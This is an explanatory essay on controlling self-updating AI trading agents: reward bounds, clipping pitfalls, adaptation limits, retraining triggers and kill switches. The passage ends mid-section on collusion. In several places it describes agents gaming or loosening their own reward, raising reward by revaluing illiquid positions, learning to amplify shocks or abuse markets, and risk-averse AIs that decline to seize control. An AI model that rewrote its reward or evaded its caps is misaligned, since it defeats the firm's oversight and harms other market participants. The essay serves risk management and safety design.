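# Safety criteria for self-updating trading agents: reward bounds, limits on adaptation, retraining triggers and overrides

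## What a self-updating trading agent is and how it can fail

A self-updating trading agent is a trading system that changes its own parameters, memory, prompts or code from new data while it is in use. Ordinary trading algorithms, which firms have used for decades, also send orders without a person placing each one, but they follow the same rules until somebody rewrites them. Self-updating is useful because markets change and a fixed strategy tends to become less profitable. It also makes the agent hard to vouch for, because even if a firm tests it thoroughly in March, a somewhat different system may be trading the firm's money in April.

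A risk manager can control that difference with bounds on the agent's reward, limits on its adaptation, triggers for retraining, and overrides. Each acts at a particular point in the agent's loop of trading and learning.

### The update loop

A hypothetical agent runs a $100 million portfolio of futures and updates itself once a day. (All its numbers are illustrative.) A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date, and its holder gains or loses as the price moves.

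Each evening the agent takes in market data, including prices, trading volumes and perhaps news. Its policy, the rule that turns this data into orders, sets a target position in every contract. A long position gains when the price rises, and a short position gains when it falls. The agent sends orders for the difference between its current and target positions, and the exchange fills some or all of them. By the next evening, the positions have made a profit or a loss after trading costs.

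A formula then turns that result into the reward, the number that training pushes the agent to make as large as possible. The simplest reward is the day's profit in dollars. The update follows:

θ_new = θ_old + η × g

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy, g is the agent's estimate of the direction in which changing θ would have raised the reward, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The agent trades with the updated policy the next day.

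Learning from the results of one's own actions in this way is called reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, a model instead learns from past examples with known outcomes, such as the state of the market at noon and the price a minute later. Many trading models update in this simpler way, by refitting a forecast on recent data, and the forecast error serves as the training signal in place of the reward.

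The agent's own orders can move the prices from which it learns. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private-sector body of wholesale market participants, describes a hypothetical reinforcement-learning agent that quotes buying and selling prices for corporate bonds. The agent treats a short-term price move caused by its own trading as a signal and trades faster in the same direction, which pushes the price further. A backtest, which simulates the strategy on past prices, will miss this effect unless its designers model it, because past prices do not respond to the agent's orders.

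### What can change, and what a firm can undo

"Update" can refer to very different operations. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys 185 studies related to trading agents that use a large language model (LLM). It sorts adaptation by method: notes and examples in the model's prompt, further training of the model, reinforcement learning, coordination among several agents, and "self-evolution", in which the agent manages its own lasting updates. For a risk manager, it is more useful to sort updates by what they change, because that determines whether anyone can read the change and reverse it.

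The easiest updates to trace and undo are changes to a parameter, one of a small set of named numbers such as the number of days over which the agent measures a trend. From a log entry with the date, the old value and the new one, a trader can see that the window went from 60 days to 20, for example, and can undo the change by restoring the old value.

Model weights are the numbers inside a neural network, and there may be billions of them. The firm can easily reverse an update by saving a complete copy of the weights beforehand and restoring it exactly. Inspecting an update is harder, because comparing two saved copies gives a very long list of small numerical differences, and nobody can tell from that list what the agent will now do in a falling market. To find out, the firm has to run both versions on the same inputs and compare their orders.

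When an LLM agent updates its memory or prompts, the changes are easy to read, but its past decisions can be hard to reconstruct. The agent stores notes on past trades and retrieves some of them before each new decision, and it may also revise its own instructions. Because it retrieves different notes on different days, a firm that wants to reconstruct a decision must have recorded the model's input at the time as well as the full set of stored notes. The underlying model may also belong to an outside vendor. In *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, found that 81% of the generative AI uses it counted relied on commercial models. If the vendor replaces the model, the firm cannot recover an earlier version of the agent just by restoring its notes.

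Changes to strategy code leave the best record, provided the agent's edits go through version control, the standard software practice of storing every change line by line. They can also have the widest effects, because they can alter the strategy, the reward or the update rule. Xia and colleagues call only changes of this sort "structural" self-evolution. AI systems already write strategy code at large firms. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, reports that Man Group's quantitative equity unit confirmed in mid-2025 that it had deployed AlphaGPT, a system that generates, codes and backtests trading ideas. This is research work, which is quite different from an agent editing its own code while it trades.

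The firm needs a fixed version of the agent to compare later versions against. This is the validated version, the last one that passed the firm's full tests. Policy drift is a change in the agent's behaviour relative to the validated version. Data drift is a change in the market data, which can happen even if the agent stays the same. Going back to the validated version restores the policy, but any positions the altered agent opened remain, and somebody has to close them at whatever price the market offers.

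### Val and Flo

In the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall (2024), then an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, distinguished two ways a deep-learning model can go wrong. He called it model failure when the model does not do what its makers asked, and model misspecification when it does what they asked but they asked for the wrong thing.

Hall's example of failure comes from image recognition. Researchers altered a picture of a panda too slightly for a person to notice, and a neural network then classified the animal as a gibbon with very high confidence. Hall wondered whether a tiny change in market prices could likewise flip a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell". An observer would find it extremely hard to tell whether the model had broken or had found something real in the prices. To illustrate misspecification, he used the thought experiment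 of a very capable machine whose goal is to make paperclips, and which ends up turning everything into paperclips. Being more capable does not give a system a better goal. It pursues whatever measure its reward is based on, even if its designers meant that measure only as a stand-in for something else.

Hall then imagined two traders. "Val" is a neural network that trades on value. It learns what an asset should cost from price history and economic data, then buys below that price and sells above it. Val might behave erratically because its training was flawed, or it might meet a market unlike any it had learned from. Hall compared the second danger with the 1998 near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel laureates among its founders, whose risk calculations did not go back as far as the turbulence of 1987.

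If Val goes on learning, which is the obvious remedy for a changed market, it may adjust too aggressively to new information. This part of Hall's argument matters most for self-updating agents. In the extreme case, called catastrophic forgetting, new training completely overwrites relationships that the network had learned before. Suppose the example agent updates every day through a calm half-year. It may lose what it learned from an earlier crisis, and the loss will not show in its profits until the next one.

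"Flo" trades on flows, modelling the other people and machines in the market to try to anticipate what they will buy and sell. Flo could do harm without malfunctioning. It could learn that unstable markets offer the largest profits, and then that its own orders can make a shock worse. Hall noted that an incentive to amplify shocks could stay hidden on normal days. He also pointed to research in which learning agents influence one another's training ("opponent shaping"), so Flo's behaviour could shift after its tests even if nobody at the firm changed it.

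The two faults need different repairs. More and better training data may help Val, but it could make Flo more skilled at what the firm does not want, so Flo's reward has to change. A risk manager looking at a bad week will often not know which fault caused it.

Hall did not think that either predictability or adaptability could be fully secured. Extensive training and tests on deliberately difficult inputs reduce erratic behaviour but do not eliminate it. Techniques that explain a network in simple terms only approximate it, and one explanation can fit several subtly different networks. He therefore concluded that trading algorithms must have internal stop limits, which cut the agent's activity at a set loss or risk, and external human oversight, including a kill switch. This seems right, because a stop limit or kill switch works even when nobody knows why the agent is failing. However, as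 Hall also mentioned, similar stop-loss rules at many firms can make them all sell at the same time.

He was describing a possible future. In May 2024 he said that he was not seeing these risks in the market.

### How far firms use such agents

At the end of 2026, some trading firms probably let parts of their systems update themselves, while keeping the whole system under human oversight and fixed rules. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change* that, on the available evidence, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research. She said this could change quickly and raised the possibility of market-wide kill switches.

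Her evidence was the FMSB review, published in February. FMSB found that AI in trading is most commonly used as a small module in a larger system, for example to forecast prices or trading volume. It observed no fully autonomous market-facing AI. People supervise the systems, and non-AI controls check each order before it reaches the market. FMSB related this to the rules on algorithmic trading, including Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 (known as RTS 6), the EU's technical standard for firms that trade by algorithm.

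The review does describe self-updating in individual components. In one illustrative case, a currency dealer's models for forecasting, risk and trading costs refine themselves on live data, and reinforcement learning adjusts order execution and client prices. Fixed limits on position, size and price then apply to every trade. The bond-trading agents described earlier, which learn continuously from their own results with little human input, belong to a hypothetical case about greater autonomy. FMSB based the review on discussions with its own members, who have some interest in its conclusion that AI in trading does not clearly need separate regulation. The review is good evidence about large dealers but weaker evidence about secretive proprietary firms.

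A much larger figure comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which found that 52% of the financial firms it surveyed are at least piloting agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal through their own sequence of steps. That includes 29% running pilots and 23% further along. The 52% covers every use of agentic AI in finance, so it does not measure the share of firms with trading agents. The most common AI uses in the survey are internal ones, such as process automation and software engineering, and more than half of the industry respondents were fintech companies.

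Surveys that ask about particular tasks find far less use of AI in trading and portfolio construction. The South African firm 27four surveyed 102 investment managers in 2026, and iAfrica's *82% of South African Investment Managers Use AI* reported the results. Among managers who said how they used AI, 90% named investment research and 2% named trading and execution. European fund associations put similar questions to 125 asset managers. *Kimondták az európai alapkezelők, mekkora elbocsátási hullámot hoz a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), from the Hungarian financial site Portfolio, reported in November that 55.2% mentioned agentic AI, but only 12.8% used AI of any kind to construct portfolios. The associations treated the 55.2% figure with caution because firms disagree about what counts as agentic.

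A few agents have traded with real money. The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade* describes how two agents, one working for the bank BNY and one for Microsoft, negotiated the price of a US Treasury trade before people approved it. BNY had fixed in advance what the agents could do and with whom. The public contest Alpha Arena gave its agents more freedom. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that eight leading language models each received $10,000 in each of four two-week competitions in US technology shares. Together they lost about a third of the capital, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. Under the same prompt, one model made 158 trades and another made 1,418. Two weeks is too short to measure trading skill, but the gap in trade counts suggests that a firm cannot rely on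 a prompt alone to determine how an agent behaves.

Researchers have gone further than firms. Xia and colleagues found 80 systems that produce trading actions and have been through a closed-loop evaluation, whether a backtest, a simulation, a benchmark or live trading. Only 47 of the 80 papers report explicit transaction costs, so the profits reported in this literature deserve some suspicion.

In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, published on 20 November by the trade publication Risk.net, St. Clair (2026) reported that traders do not expect agents to take over soon and cite the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Their managers are less sure. In another Risk.net article, *AI could shrink trader roles*, one senior figure asks whether a desk might replace ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager. Both groups have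 an interest in the answer. Firms also do not advertise their best systems. In *FILS US 2026*, a preview of a bond-market conference, Barnes reported limited live use in core trading work but suspected that panel speakers were describing the conservative end of what firms are building.

### The example agent in numbers

The $100 million futures agent has an annual volatility of 10%, so the standard deviation of its yearly result is $10 million. Its Sharpe ratio is 1 while its strategy works. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns. Futures tie up only a deposit, and the rest of the cash can earn interest separately, so the trading profit counts as return above the risk-free rate. A ratio of 1 therefore means an average trading profit of $10 million a year.

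The agent keeps a fixed position scale: it does not enlarge its positions after gains or shrink them after losses. Gains then add up without compounding. If the days are also independent of one another, the mean grows in proportion to the number of days and the standard deviation in proportion to its square root. With 252 trading days in a year:

daily mean = $10 million / 252 ≈ $40,000

daily standard deviation = $10 million / √252 ≈ $630,000

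The noise in one day's result is about sixteen times the average gain the agent is meant to earn. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the agent loses money on about 47.5% of days when it is working perfectly, and on 50% of days if the strategy stops working and the mean falls to zero. A month of results is too little data for a person or the update rule to detect that difference. An agent that makes a large update after each day's profit or loss mostly learns from noise.

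Two measures of loss complete the picture. Expected shortfall is the average loss on the worst days, for some stated share of days. For the worst 2.5%, about six days a year, the normal distribution puts that average 2.34 standard deviations below the mean:

expected shortfall = 2.34 × $630,000 − $40,000 ≈ $1.43 million

Real markets produce more extreme days than the normal distribution allows, so the true figure would be higher.

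Drawdown is the fall in the portfolio's value from its highest point so far. If the portfolio climbs to $108 million and slips to $103 million, the drawdown is $5 million. This agent's long-run average drawdown is also about $5 million. For a steady process of this kind, the average is roughly the annual variance divided by twice the annual mean, which here is (10 × 10) / (2 × 10) in millions of dollars. By the same approximation, the agent is more than $10 million below its peak on roughly one day in eight, even when nothing is wrong.

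### Where the four controls act

Reward bounds apply after the agent makes a profit or loss and before it updates on that result. They determine which results the agent gets credit for and how much any single result can count, and they are the main defence against a Flo.

Limits on adaptation cap both the size of each day's update and the agent's total distance from the validated version. The second cap matters because two hundred small updates in the same direction can add up to a large change. The limits are meant partly to slow catastrophic forgetting.

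Retraining triggers monitor the update loop from outside it. They compare incoming data and the agent's recent behaviour with what the firm saw at validation, and signal that the agent needs refitting when the daily update can no longer adjust to the changes. The refitted agent must pass tests before its policy is used to trade.

Overrides act between the policy and the market. A hard block stops any order that breaks a limit, and traders cannot override it. A kill function immediately cancels all of the firm's unexecuted orders, or any chosen subset. FMSB places such controls outside the AI layer. This placement matters for a self-updating agent because a cap on order size keeps protecting the firm only if the agent's updates cannot change the cap.

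## How the reward is defined and bounded

Over many updates, the reward formula largely determines what kind of trader the agent becomes. A risk manager might therefore ask for a "tight" reward. This can mean a reward that closely fits what the firm wants, such as steady profit after costs, or one that reinforces only a narrow range of behaviour.

Limiting how much any single day can count narrows the reward's range but makes it a less accurate measure of the firm's results, because the firm's real losses have no such limit.

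### Common rewards and what they miss

The simplest reward, the day's profit after trading costs, is:

R_t = V_t − V_(t−1)

Here V_t is the value of the portfolio at the end of day t. This reward has the advantage that its daily values add up to the total profit, but it does not penalize risk. If the agent's current positions have a positive expected profit, doubling their size doubles that profit, and the reward gives the agent no reason to limit their size.

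A common variant is the logarithm of V_t / V_(t−1). *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025) explains that these log returns add up to the log of total growth in wealth. The logarithm discourages extreme bets, since losing everything would give a reward of minus infinity. But the position it favours is roughly the expected return divided by the variance. For the example agent, with a 10% return and 10% volatility, that is 0.10 / 0.01, or ten times its present size. At that size, its volatility would be about 100% a year, which hardly any firm would accept.

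Profit is also a noisy signal. *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026) reduces the noise by subtracting the market's log return from the agent's. If the agent is too small to move the market, this leaves the best policy unchanged but removes swings in the reward that the agent did not cause. It probably helps less with a futures portfolio that goes both long and short, because no single market return explains the results.

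A mean-variance reward charges for risk directly:

R = q × m − (g / 2) × q² × s²

Here q is the size of the position, m is the expected profit per unit, s² is the variance of that profit, and g is the firm's chosen level of risk aversion. The expected profit grows in proportion to q, while the charge grows with its square, so beyond some size a larger position lowers the reward. Setting the slope to zero gives m − g × q × s² = 0, and the best position is:

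q = m / (g × s²)

This reward penalizes unexpected gains as much as unexpected losses. It gives the same score to a strategy with frequent small gains and rare large losses as to one with frequent small losses and rare large gains, if their returns have the same mean and variance.

The Sharpe ratio has a practical problem as a reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026) notes that it describes a whole period, so it does not suit an agent that learns day by day. The usual solution is the differential Sharpe ratio, associated with John Moody and Matthew Saffell, which measures how much the latest return changes a running estimate of the ratio. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) uses this version:

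D_t = z_t − ½ × S_(t−1) × z_t²

Here z_t is the day's return minus its running mean, divided by its running standard deviation, and S_(t−1) is the running Sharpe ratio through the previous day. Each new return moves the running figures by a small fixed fraction.

For a daily trader, the squared term has little effect. The example agent's daily Sharpe ratio is about 0.063, so a loss of three standard deviations scores −3.28 and an equally large gain scores +2.72. The reward is therefore close to profit rescaled by recent volatility. Leverage also barely changes the reward, because doubling every position doubles both the mean and the standard deviation and leaves their ratio unchanged.

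An agent can also raise a ratio by shrinking its denominator. The reward in *A Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* (2025) includes the average return divided by beta, the portfolio's sensitivity to the market. Under the formula as written, an agent with a small positive return could earn an almost unlimited reward by bringing its beta close to zero. A reward that includes a ratio therefore needs a minimum value for the denominator.

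Expected shortfall targets the large losses that variance handles poorly. A simple version is:

R = average profit − k × expected shortfall

Defining the reward as average profit minus k times expected shortfall has two weaknesses for a self-updating agent. First, expected shortfall is estimated from very little data, since the worst 2.5% of a 60-day window is one and a half days. Second, both terms grow in proportion to the position. The example agent earns $40,000 on an average day and has an expected shortfall of $1.43 million, so the terms balance when k is about 2.8%. Below that value a larger position is always better, and above it the best position is zero. Small errors in the estimates could therefore switch the agent between increasing its position and closing it, which is a good reason to use expected shortfall as a limit instead of a penalty.

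A drawdown penalty can apply to the level of the drawdown or only to increases in it. *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (2026) penalizes the squared level every day, so an old loss keeps reducing the agent's reward until the portfolio recovers. Taken literally, the published coefficients make the penalty for a day spent 1% below the peak ten times the reward for a 1% gain. This is easy to miss from the coefficients alone, so a risk manager should ask how much profit would offset each penalty.

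*PPO-HRAP* (2026) penalizes the agent only when a drawdown gets worse, and the penalty is larger when the VIX, an index of expected volatility in US shares, is unusually high. The penalty is therefore smallest in calm markets, where an agent may build up the positions that lose most in the next shock. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling* also penalizes increases in drawdown, but squares each increase. Ten separate one-point falls then carry a tenth of the penalty of a single ten-point fall, so the agent can lose money slowly with little penalty.

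Market-making agents quote prices to buy and to sell and earn the gap between them. Their reward usually includes a penalty on inventory, the position they build up when customers trade mostly in one direction. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that this penalty lowered both the average cash flow and its variability. It cut the standard deviation from 8.20 to 2.81 with an inventory capacity of two lots, but reduced it only modestly with a capacity of twenty. The paper concludes that a fixed penalty does not control inventory well where the pace of trading depends on the state of the market.

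### Why the agent needs a cap outside its reward

The mean-variance formula shows how an agent can break a firm's risk limits while maximising a sensible reward. Let q = 1 stand for the example agent's usual positions. In millions of dollars a year, m is 10 and s² is 100. A risk aversion of g = 0.1 then makes the usual positions exactly right:

q = 10 / (0.1 × 100) = 1

If the agent overestimates m at $20 million, it doubles its positions and its risk. The true mean is still $10 million per unit, so its real score falls from 5 to 0, which is the score of an agent that never trades.

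An error of this size is common. The standard deviation of one year's result is $10 million, so an agent that estimates m from one year of trading will get $20 million or more about one time in six. Errors in the variance can be worse. If the agent estimates its volatility from a calm half-year and gets 5% instead of 10%, s² falls to 25 and the best position becomes four times its usual size.

A neural network may never calculate m or s² explicitly, but it can make the equivalent mistake by learning too much from a lucky or quiet period. The risk charge offers little protection because it relies on the same recent data, so it is lowest when the agent most underestimates the danger.

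A fixed cap does not depend on those estimates. If the firm limits q to 1.5, both errors above lead to a position of 1.5 and a true score of 3.75. The firm gives up some profit when a larger position is justified, but that seems acceptable given how hard it is to know when one is.

In *AllocFlow*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to choose portfolios of cryptocurrency futures, with no hard limit on total portfolio size. The training reward rescaled all candidate portfolios to the same total size, so it compared their holdings but not their size. When they trained the network for longer and without first teaching it to imitate an existing strategy, its positions drifted to 4.5 times its capital and its drawdown exceeded its capital. Their main version, which began with imitation and stayed tied to that starting policy, did not fail in this way.

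### Penalties and constraints

A penalty puts a price on breaking a limit. Suppose the firm wants the agent to stay within 1.5 times its usual positions, and pays it this reward each day:

R = profit − $60,000 × max(0, q − 1.5)

An extra unit of q earns $40,000 on an average day, less than the $60,000 penalty for each unit beyond the limit, so an agent with accurate estimates stays inside the limit. If a lucky year leads the agent to estimate $80,000, it will exceed the limit because it expects to gain $20,000 per extra unit after the penalty. With a higher penalty, the agent would still exceed the limit if its overestimate or the actual profit were large enough.

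A constraint states the limit separately from the goal. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost, C, and a limit on its average, d:

maximise the expected reward, subject to expected C ≤ d

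Training usually turns this back into a single number, reward − λ × (C − d), and adjusts the multiplier λ as it goes:

λ_new = max(0, λ + a × (C − d))

λ rises when the agent exceeds the limit, which increases the penalty for further breaches, and falls when the agent stays below it. λ is still a penalty weight, but the algorithm searches for the value that makes the agent comply, so nobody has to guess it in advance.

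The agent can breach its limit during the search for λ. Suppose its average position must not exceed 1, its broker's margin rules stop it at 1.5, and it estimates that each unit earns $80,000 a day. λ starts at zero, and a is set to $10,000. Each day at 1.5 raises λ by $5,000, so the agent stays over the limit for about 16 trading days, until λ reaches $80,000 and cancels the expected profit. It then closes its positions, λ falls, and the agent goes back to 1.5. With profit as the only reward, it ends up spending about two days in three at 1.5 and one at zero. Its average position is then 1, which satisfies the constraint, but it is above 1 on most days.

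A charge for risk or trading costs would smooth these swings, but a market change can still make a self-updating agent's old λ too low, and the agent then has to breach the limit again before λ rises enough. A learned constraint suits quantities the firm cares about on average, such as monthly turnover.

If even one breach would be serious, the designer should make it impossible. The system in *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (Saidd, 2026) recalculates before every step which of ten actions the account's margin and current position allow, and replaces a forbidden action with "hold". Wang and colleagues' network subtracts the average weight from every position so that its long and short positions always balance, though they point out that this does not bound the portfolio's risk. Hard blocks outside the agent apply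 the same idea to its orders.

### How clipping can hide a disaster

Clipping replaces any reward outside a set range with the nearest end of the range. Designers use it because one extreme day could otherwise cause a huge update. According to Saidd, clipping stabilises early training and keeps the order of rewards inside the range, but it compresses large rewards.

Consider a hypothetical strategy that gains 0.1% on 99 days in 100 and loses 20% on the other. Its true average is:

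0.99 × 0.1% − 0.01 × 20% ≈ −0.10% a day

If the firm clips daily rewards at plus and minus 1%, the 20% loss counts as 1%:

0.99 × 0.1% − 0.01 × 1% ≈ +0.09% a day

The agent now learns a strategy that loses money. This reward is tight in the sense that it is narrow, and that narrowness hides tail risk.

Clipping can also teach an agent to stop hedging. Suppose a hedge costs 0.05% a day and halves the large loss, improving the true average return from about −0.10% to −0.05%. After clipping, the day of the large loss scores −1% with or without the hedge. The reward therefore includes the hedge's cost but not its benefit, and the average reward falls from about +0.09% to +0.04%.

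The net amount that clipping removes is a better measure of this than the number of clipped days, which is unreliable. The same range would clip the example agent's results on about 11 days in 100, with little harm, because it would trim gains and losses almost equally. It clips the disastrous strategy's results on only 1 day in 100, but the net amount removed is 0.19% a day, nearly all of it from losses. Saidd's system logs the reward before and after clipping at every step, so the net amount is easy to calculate.

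Under Saidd's settings, clipping can weaken a penalty. Forced liquidation, when the broker closes the account's positions, has a weight of 2.0, by far the largest penalty weight, but the clipping range is −1 to +1. If a liquidation scores −1 before weighting, clipping reduces the penalty from −2 to −1.

There is little direct evidence on clipping in trading. *Adaptive and Regime-Aware RL for Portfolio Optimization* (2025) compared versions of an agent over five training runs each. The clipped version had a higher Sharpe ratio (1.07 against 0.83) but a deeper maximum drawdown (72.6% against 68.9%), which is consistent with clipping steadying learning and hiding large losses. However, the simulated portfolios grew to around a trillion, so the result deserves little weight.

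One alternative is to clip gains but not losses. The agent would then learn the correct average for the strategy above, but the bad day would cause a very large update, which a separate limit on update size can prevent. No choice of reward helps before the first large loss, though. The strategy has a 37% chance of going 100 days without one, and even an unclipped reward would look excellent throughout that time.

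### Experiments with different rewards

Wang and colleagues provide one of the clearest recent comparisons. Their network first learned to imitate a trading strategy, then trained further by comparing eight candidate portfolios at a time over the same 24 hours of prices. They tested it on hourly data from November 2024 to December 2025, trading the 20 most active cryptocurrency futures with a fee of 0.05% on the value of each trade. Only the reward used in the second stage differed between these versions:

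| Training reward | Annual return after fees | Maximum drawdown | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 27.8% | 29.1% | 0.95 |
| Sharpe ratio | 51.4% | 12.8% | 2.19 |
| Cumulative return | 60.6% | 16.8% | 2.15 |
| Mean return | 58.4% | 17.2% | 2.05 |
| "Risk-adjusted return" | −10.6% | 28.6% | −0.48 |

As expected, the Sharpe reward produced the smallest drawdown and the return-based rewards earned more. The reward in the last row lost money even though its name sounds prudent, so a risk manager cannot approve a reward based on its name.

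A reward that more closely matches what the firm wants can apparently be harder for an agent to learn from. When Wang and colleagues included trading fees in the Sharpe reward, the agent traded less, but its maximum drawdown doubled to 26.0%. The drawdown also rose, to 18.1%, when they made the reward depend on the total size of the portfolio.

Saidd added penalties step by step to the reward of an agent trading the euro against the dollar, using hourly data from 2022 to 2024. The simulator charged for the spread, commission, overnight financing and slippage, the gap between the expected and actual price of a trade. With profit as the only reward, the agent returned 27.8% with a maximum drawdown of 10.5%. The next version returned only 12.2%. The second-to-last version returned 24.6%, and the last, with all eleven components, did best, returning 57.1% with a maximum drawdown of 2.3%. Each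 version was trained only once and measured on its training data, so these results cannot show that an agent with the full reward would trade better in future.

They do illustrate a theoretical point that Saidd draws on. Extra reward terms are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if they add or subtract points according to how a fixed score of the agent's situation changes. Penalties for drawdown or turnover generally do not work this way, so each one can change which policy is best. These changes interact, so the firm has to test the complete reward.

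A reward term sometimes makes little difference. *MLP-Initialized Reinforcement Learning for Exit Timing in SPX Short-Straddle Portfolios* (2026) studied an agent that decides when to exit a short straddle, a position that sells options on the S&P 500 index and loses when the index moves sharply. Removing the expected-shortfall term from the reward raised the average return from 35.6% to 36.8% and worsened the maximum drawdown from 4.00% to 4.16%. Returns varied by more than that across the five training runs, so the term's effect is uncertain.

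*Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning* (2026) leaves transaction costs out of its training objective because the cost of a trade depends on the previous position, which its simple model does not record. It deducts the costs in the trading test, so the results reflect them, but the agent has had no chance to learn that frequent trading is expensive.

Xia and colleagues found that only 50 of the 80 trading-agent studies they examined closely reported splitting their data by time, which keeps an agent from training on data from after the test period. Wang and colleagues' policy did well on six further months of data, but they had stopped training it by then, so the result is little evidence of how the same reward would affect an agent that kept updating.

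### Training agents to be risk-averse

One proposal is to make caution part of the agent's preferences. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training powerful AI systems in general to value each extra dollar, or unit of computing power, less than the one before. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If it turned out to have goals its developers did not intend, it should prefer a modest, reliable payment to a risky attempt to seize control.

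Forethought also argues that risk aversion is unusually easy to reward correctly. It is hard to judge whether an AI has followed instructions across millions of lines of code, but a developer can simply calculate which of two gambles a cautious agent should choose. The recommended formula is:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−a × w)

Here w is wealth and a is the degree of risk aversion. An agent with this utility does not take more risk as it gets richer. If profits follow a normal distribution, maximising average utility leads to the same position as maximising the mean-variance reward, with a in place of g.

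The formula flattens out for large gains but not for large losses, so it avoids the fault of symmetric clipping. With $100 million and a = 0.1 per million dollars, the strategy with the rare 20% loss loses about $100,000 a day on average, but the formula scores it the same as a guaranteed loss of about $530,000 a day.

Forethought uses w for the AI's own wealth, meaning the resources it controls. It compares such an AI to hedge-fund traders, who are cautious with their own money but whose pay encourages them to take more risk with the fund's. A trading firm would more naturally apply the formula to its own profits, which would shape the agent's trades but would not show how the agent behaves when its own resources are at stake.

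Forethought acknowledges that developers can train only on small gambles and have to hope that the caution carries over to large ones. The report suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000, and says that initial experiments on language models found substantial but imperfect transfer to very high stakes. Forethought also acknowledges that a very risk-averse AI might prefer an almost certain theft of $10 to a larger but less certain payment, or might disobey instructions that it thinks would make a catastrophe more likely.

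I think the bigger difficulty for a trading agent is that caution works only on risks the agent can estimate. If its data contains no crash, the strategy with the rare 20% loss looks like a steady gain with no variance. A risk-averse agent would then favor it even more, and because s² would be near zero, the formula for the best position would give an enormous one.

### When the reward stops the agent trading

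A reward can also be so restrictive that doing nothing is the best policy. The example agent earns only $40,000 on an average day, so if its penalties for normal trading exceed that, it will get a higher reward by holding no positions. A turnover penalty can discourage hedging in the same way, because every hedging trade incurs the penalty but the benefit appears only on rare bad days.

A market-making agent rewarded for profit can learn not to trade, which guarantees no losses. *JaxMARL-HFT* (2025), which trains agents on recorded order data, found that its market maker most often chose not to trade. Adding an inventory penalty made the problem worse. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (Lejmi, 2026) reports that the JaxMARL-HFT market maker chose not to trade between 61% and 98% of the time, depending on the training run.

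When Lejmi removed the no-trade option from the same design, the agent mostly switched to quoting prices so far from the market that nobody would trade with it. Lejmi concluded that the reward was at fault, restored the option, and controlled inventory with a position cap and a loss stop outside the reward. The redesigned agent quoted more often and lost less on new data from the prediction market Polymarket. This is encouraging for limits outside the reward, but it doesn't prove that they caused the improvement, because Lejmi changed the agent's inputs and actions at the same time and trained each version only once. No version was profitable on average.

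In a small study, *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making*, Nand and Guney (2026) simulated trading in a single stock. An agent rewarded only for profit largely stopped trading, while one with penalties for high inventory and low cash kept trading and earned more. Episodes ended when the agent ran out of cash, so the penalties may have helped it avoid an early end. The simulated customers also had no inside knowledge, which makes holding inventory much safer than in a real market.

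A firm can catch this failure by comparing how often the agent trades, how large its positions are and how much of its risk it hedges with the validated version. Loss limits can miss the failure because an agent that has stopped trading will not trigger them.

### Who may change the reward

The process that updates the agent must not be able to edit its reward, because loosening the reward is often the easiest way to raise it. Under the mean-variance reward, the example agent's usual positions score 5. If an update halves the risk aversion g, the same positions score 7.5, and doubling them then raises the score to 10. Under the original g, the doubled positions would score 0.

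The risk that an agent will change its own reward is most obvious for agents that rewrite their own code, but it applies to other agents too. An LLM agent may keep its goals in a prompt or notes file that it can revise. An agent that calculates its own profit could raise its reward by changing how it values contracts that rarely trade. The firm should therefore keep the reward code where neither the agent nor its updater has write permission, and take profits and position values from the firm's own accounting records.

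Some numbers inside a reward have to change, such as the running averages in the differential Sharpe ratio and the multiplier λ in a learned constraint. The updater can adjust these by a fixed rule, provided the firm logs every value. It should not be able to change the rule, the limit d or the definition of the cost.

A sensible arrangement is for the trading desk to propose changes to the reward, the risk function to approve them, and someone who did not design them to test them. The desk should not approve its own proposals, because a looser reward usually permits larger positions and traders' pay may depend on the profits. Any change to the formula, weights or clipping range changes the agent's goal, so the firm should treat it as a material change even if the policy has not yet changed.

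The firm also needs a fixed measure of performance that the agent does not train on. *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* describes a small-scale example in which the agent trains on returns above the market, but its designers choose between saved versions using the Sharpe ratio of the actual portfolio. If the reward keeps rising while the separate measure stays flat or falls, the agent is probably exploiting a gap between its reward and what the firm wants.

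## Harms to the market that the agent's reward does not count

A reward can match the firm's wishes exactly and still leave out harm to other people. If the example agent buys a contract cheaply because it misled the seller, the firm's accounts will show a good trade, and so will any performance measure based on them. More generally, Hall observed that every trader tries to maximise return, while the common good is a stable, efficient market. Human traders have the same incentive, but they know that market abuse is illegal and could end their careers. An agent that learns only from profit has no incentive to avoid such abuse unless someone adds one.

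The harm can take the form of collusion, manipulation or herding. Collusion has the most detailed evidence, although all of it comes from simulations.

### How two learning traders can collude without an agreement

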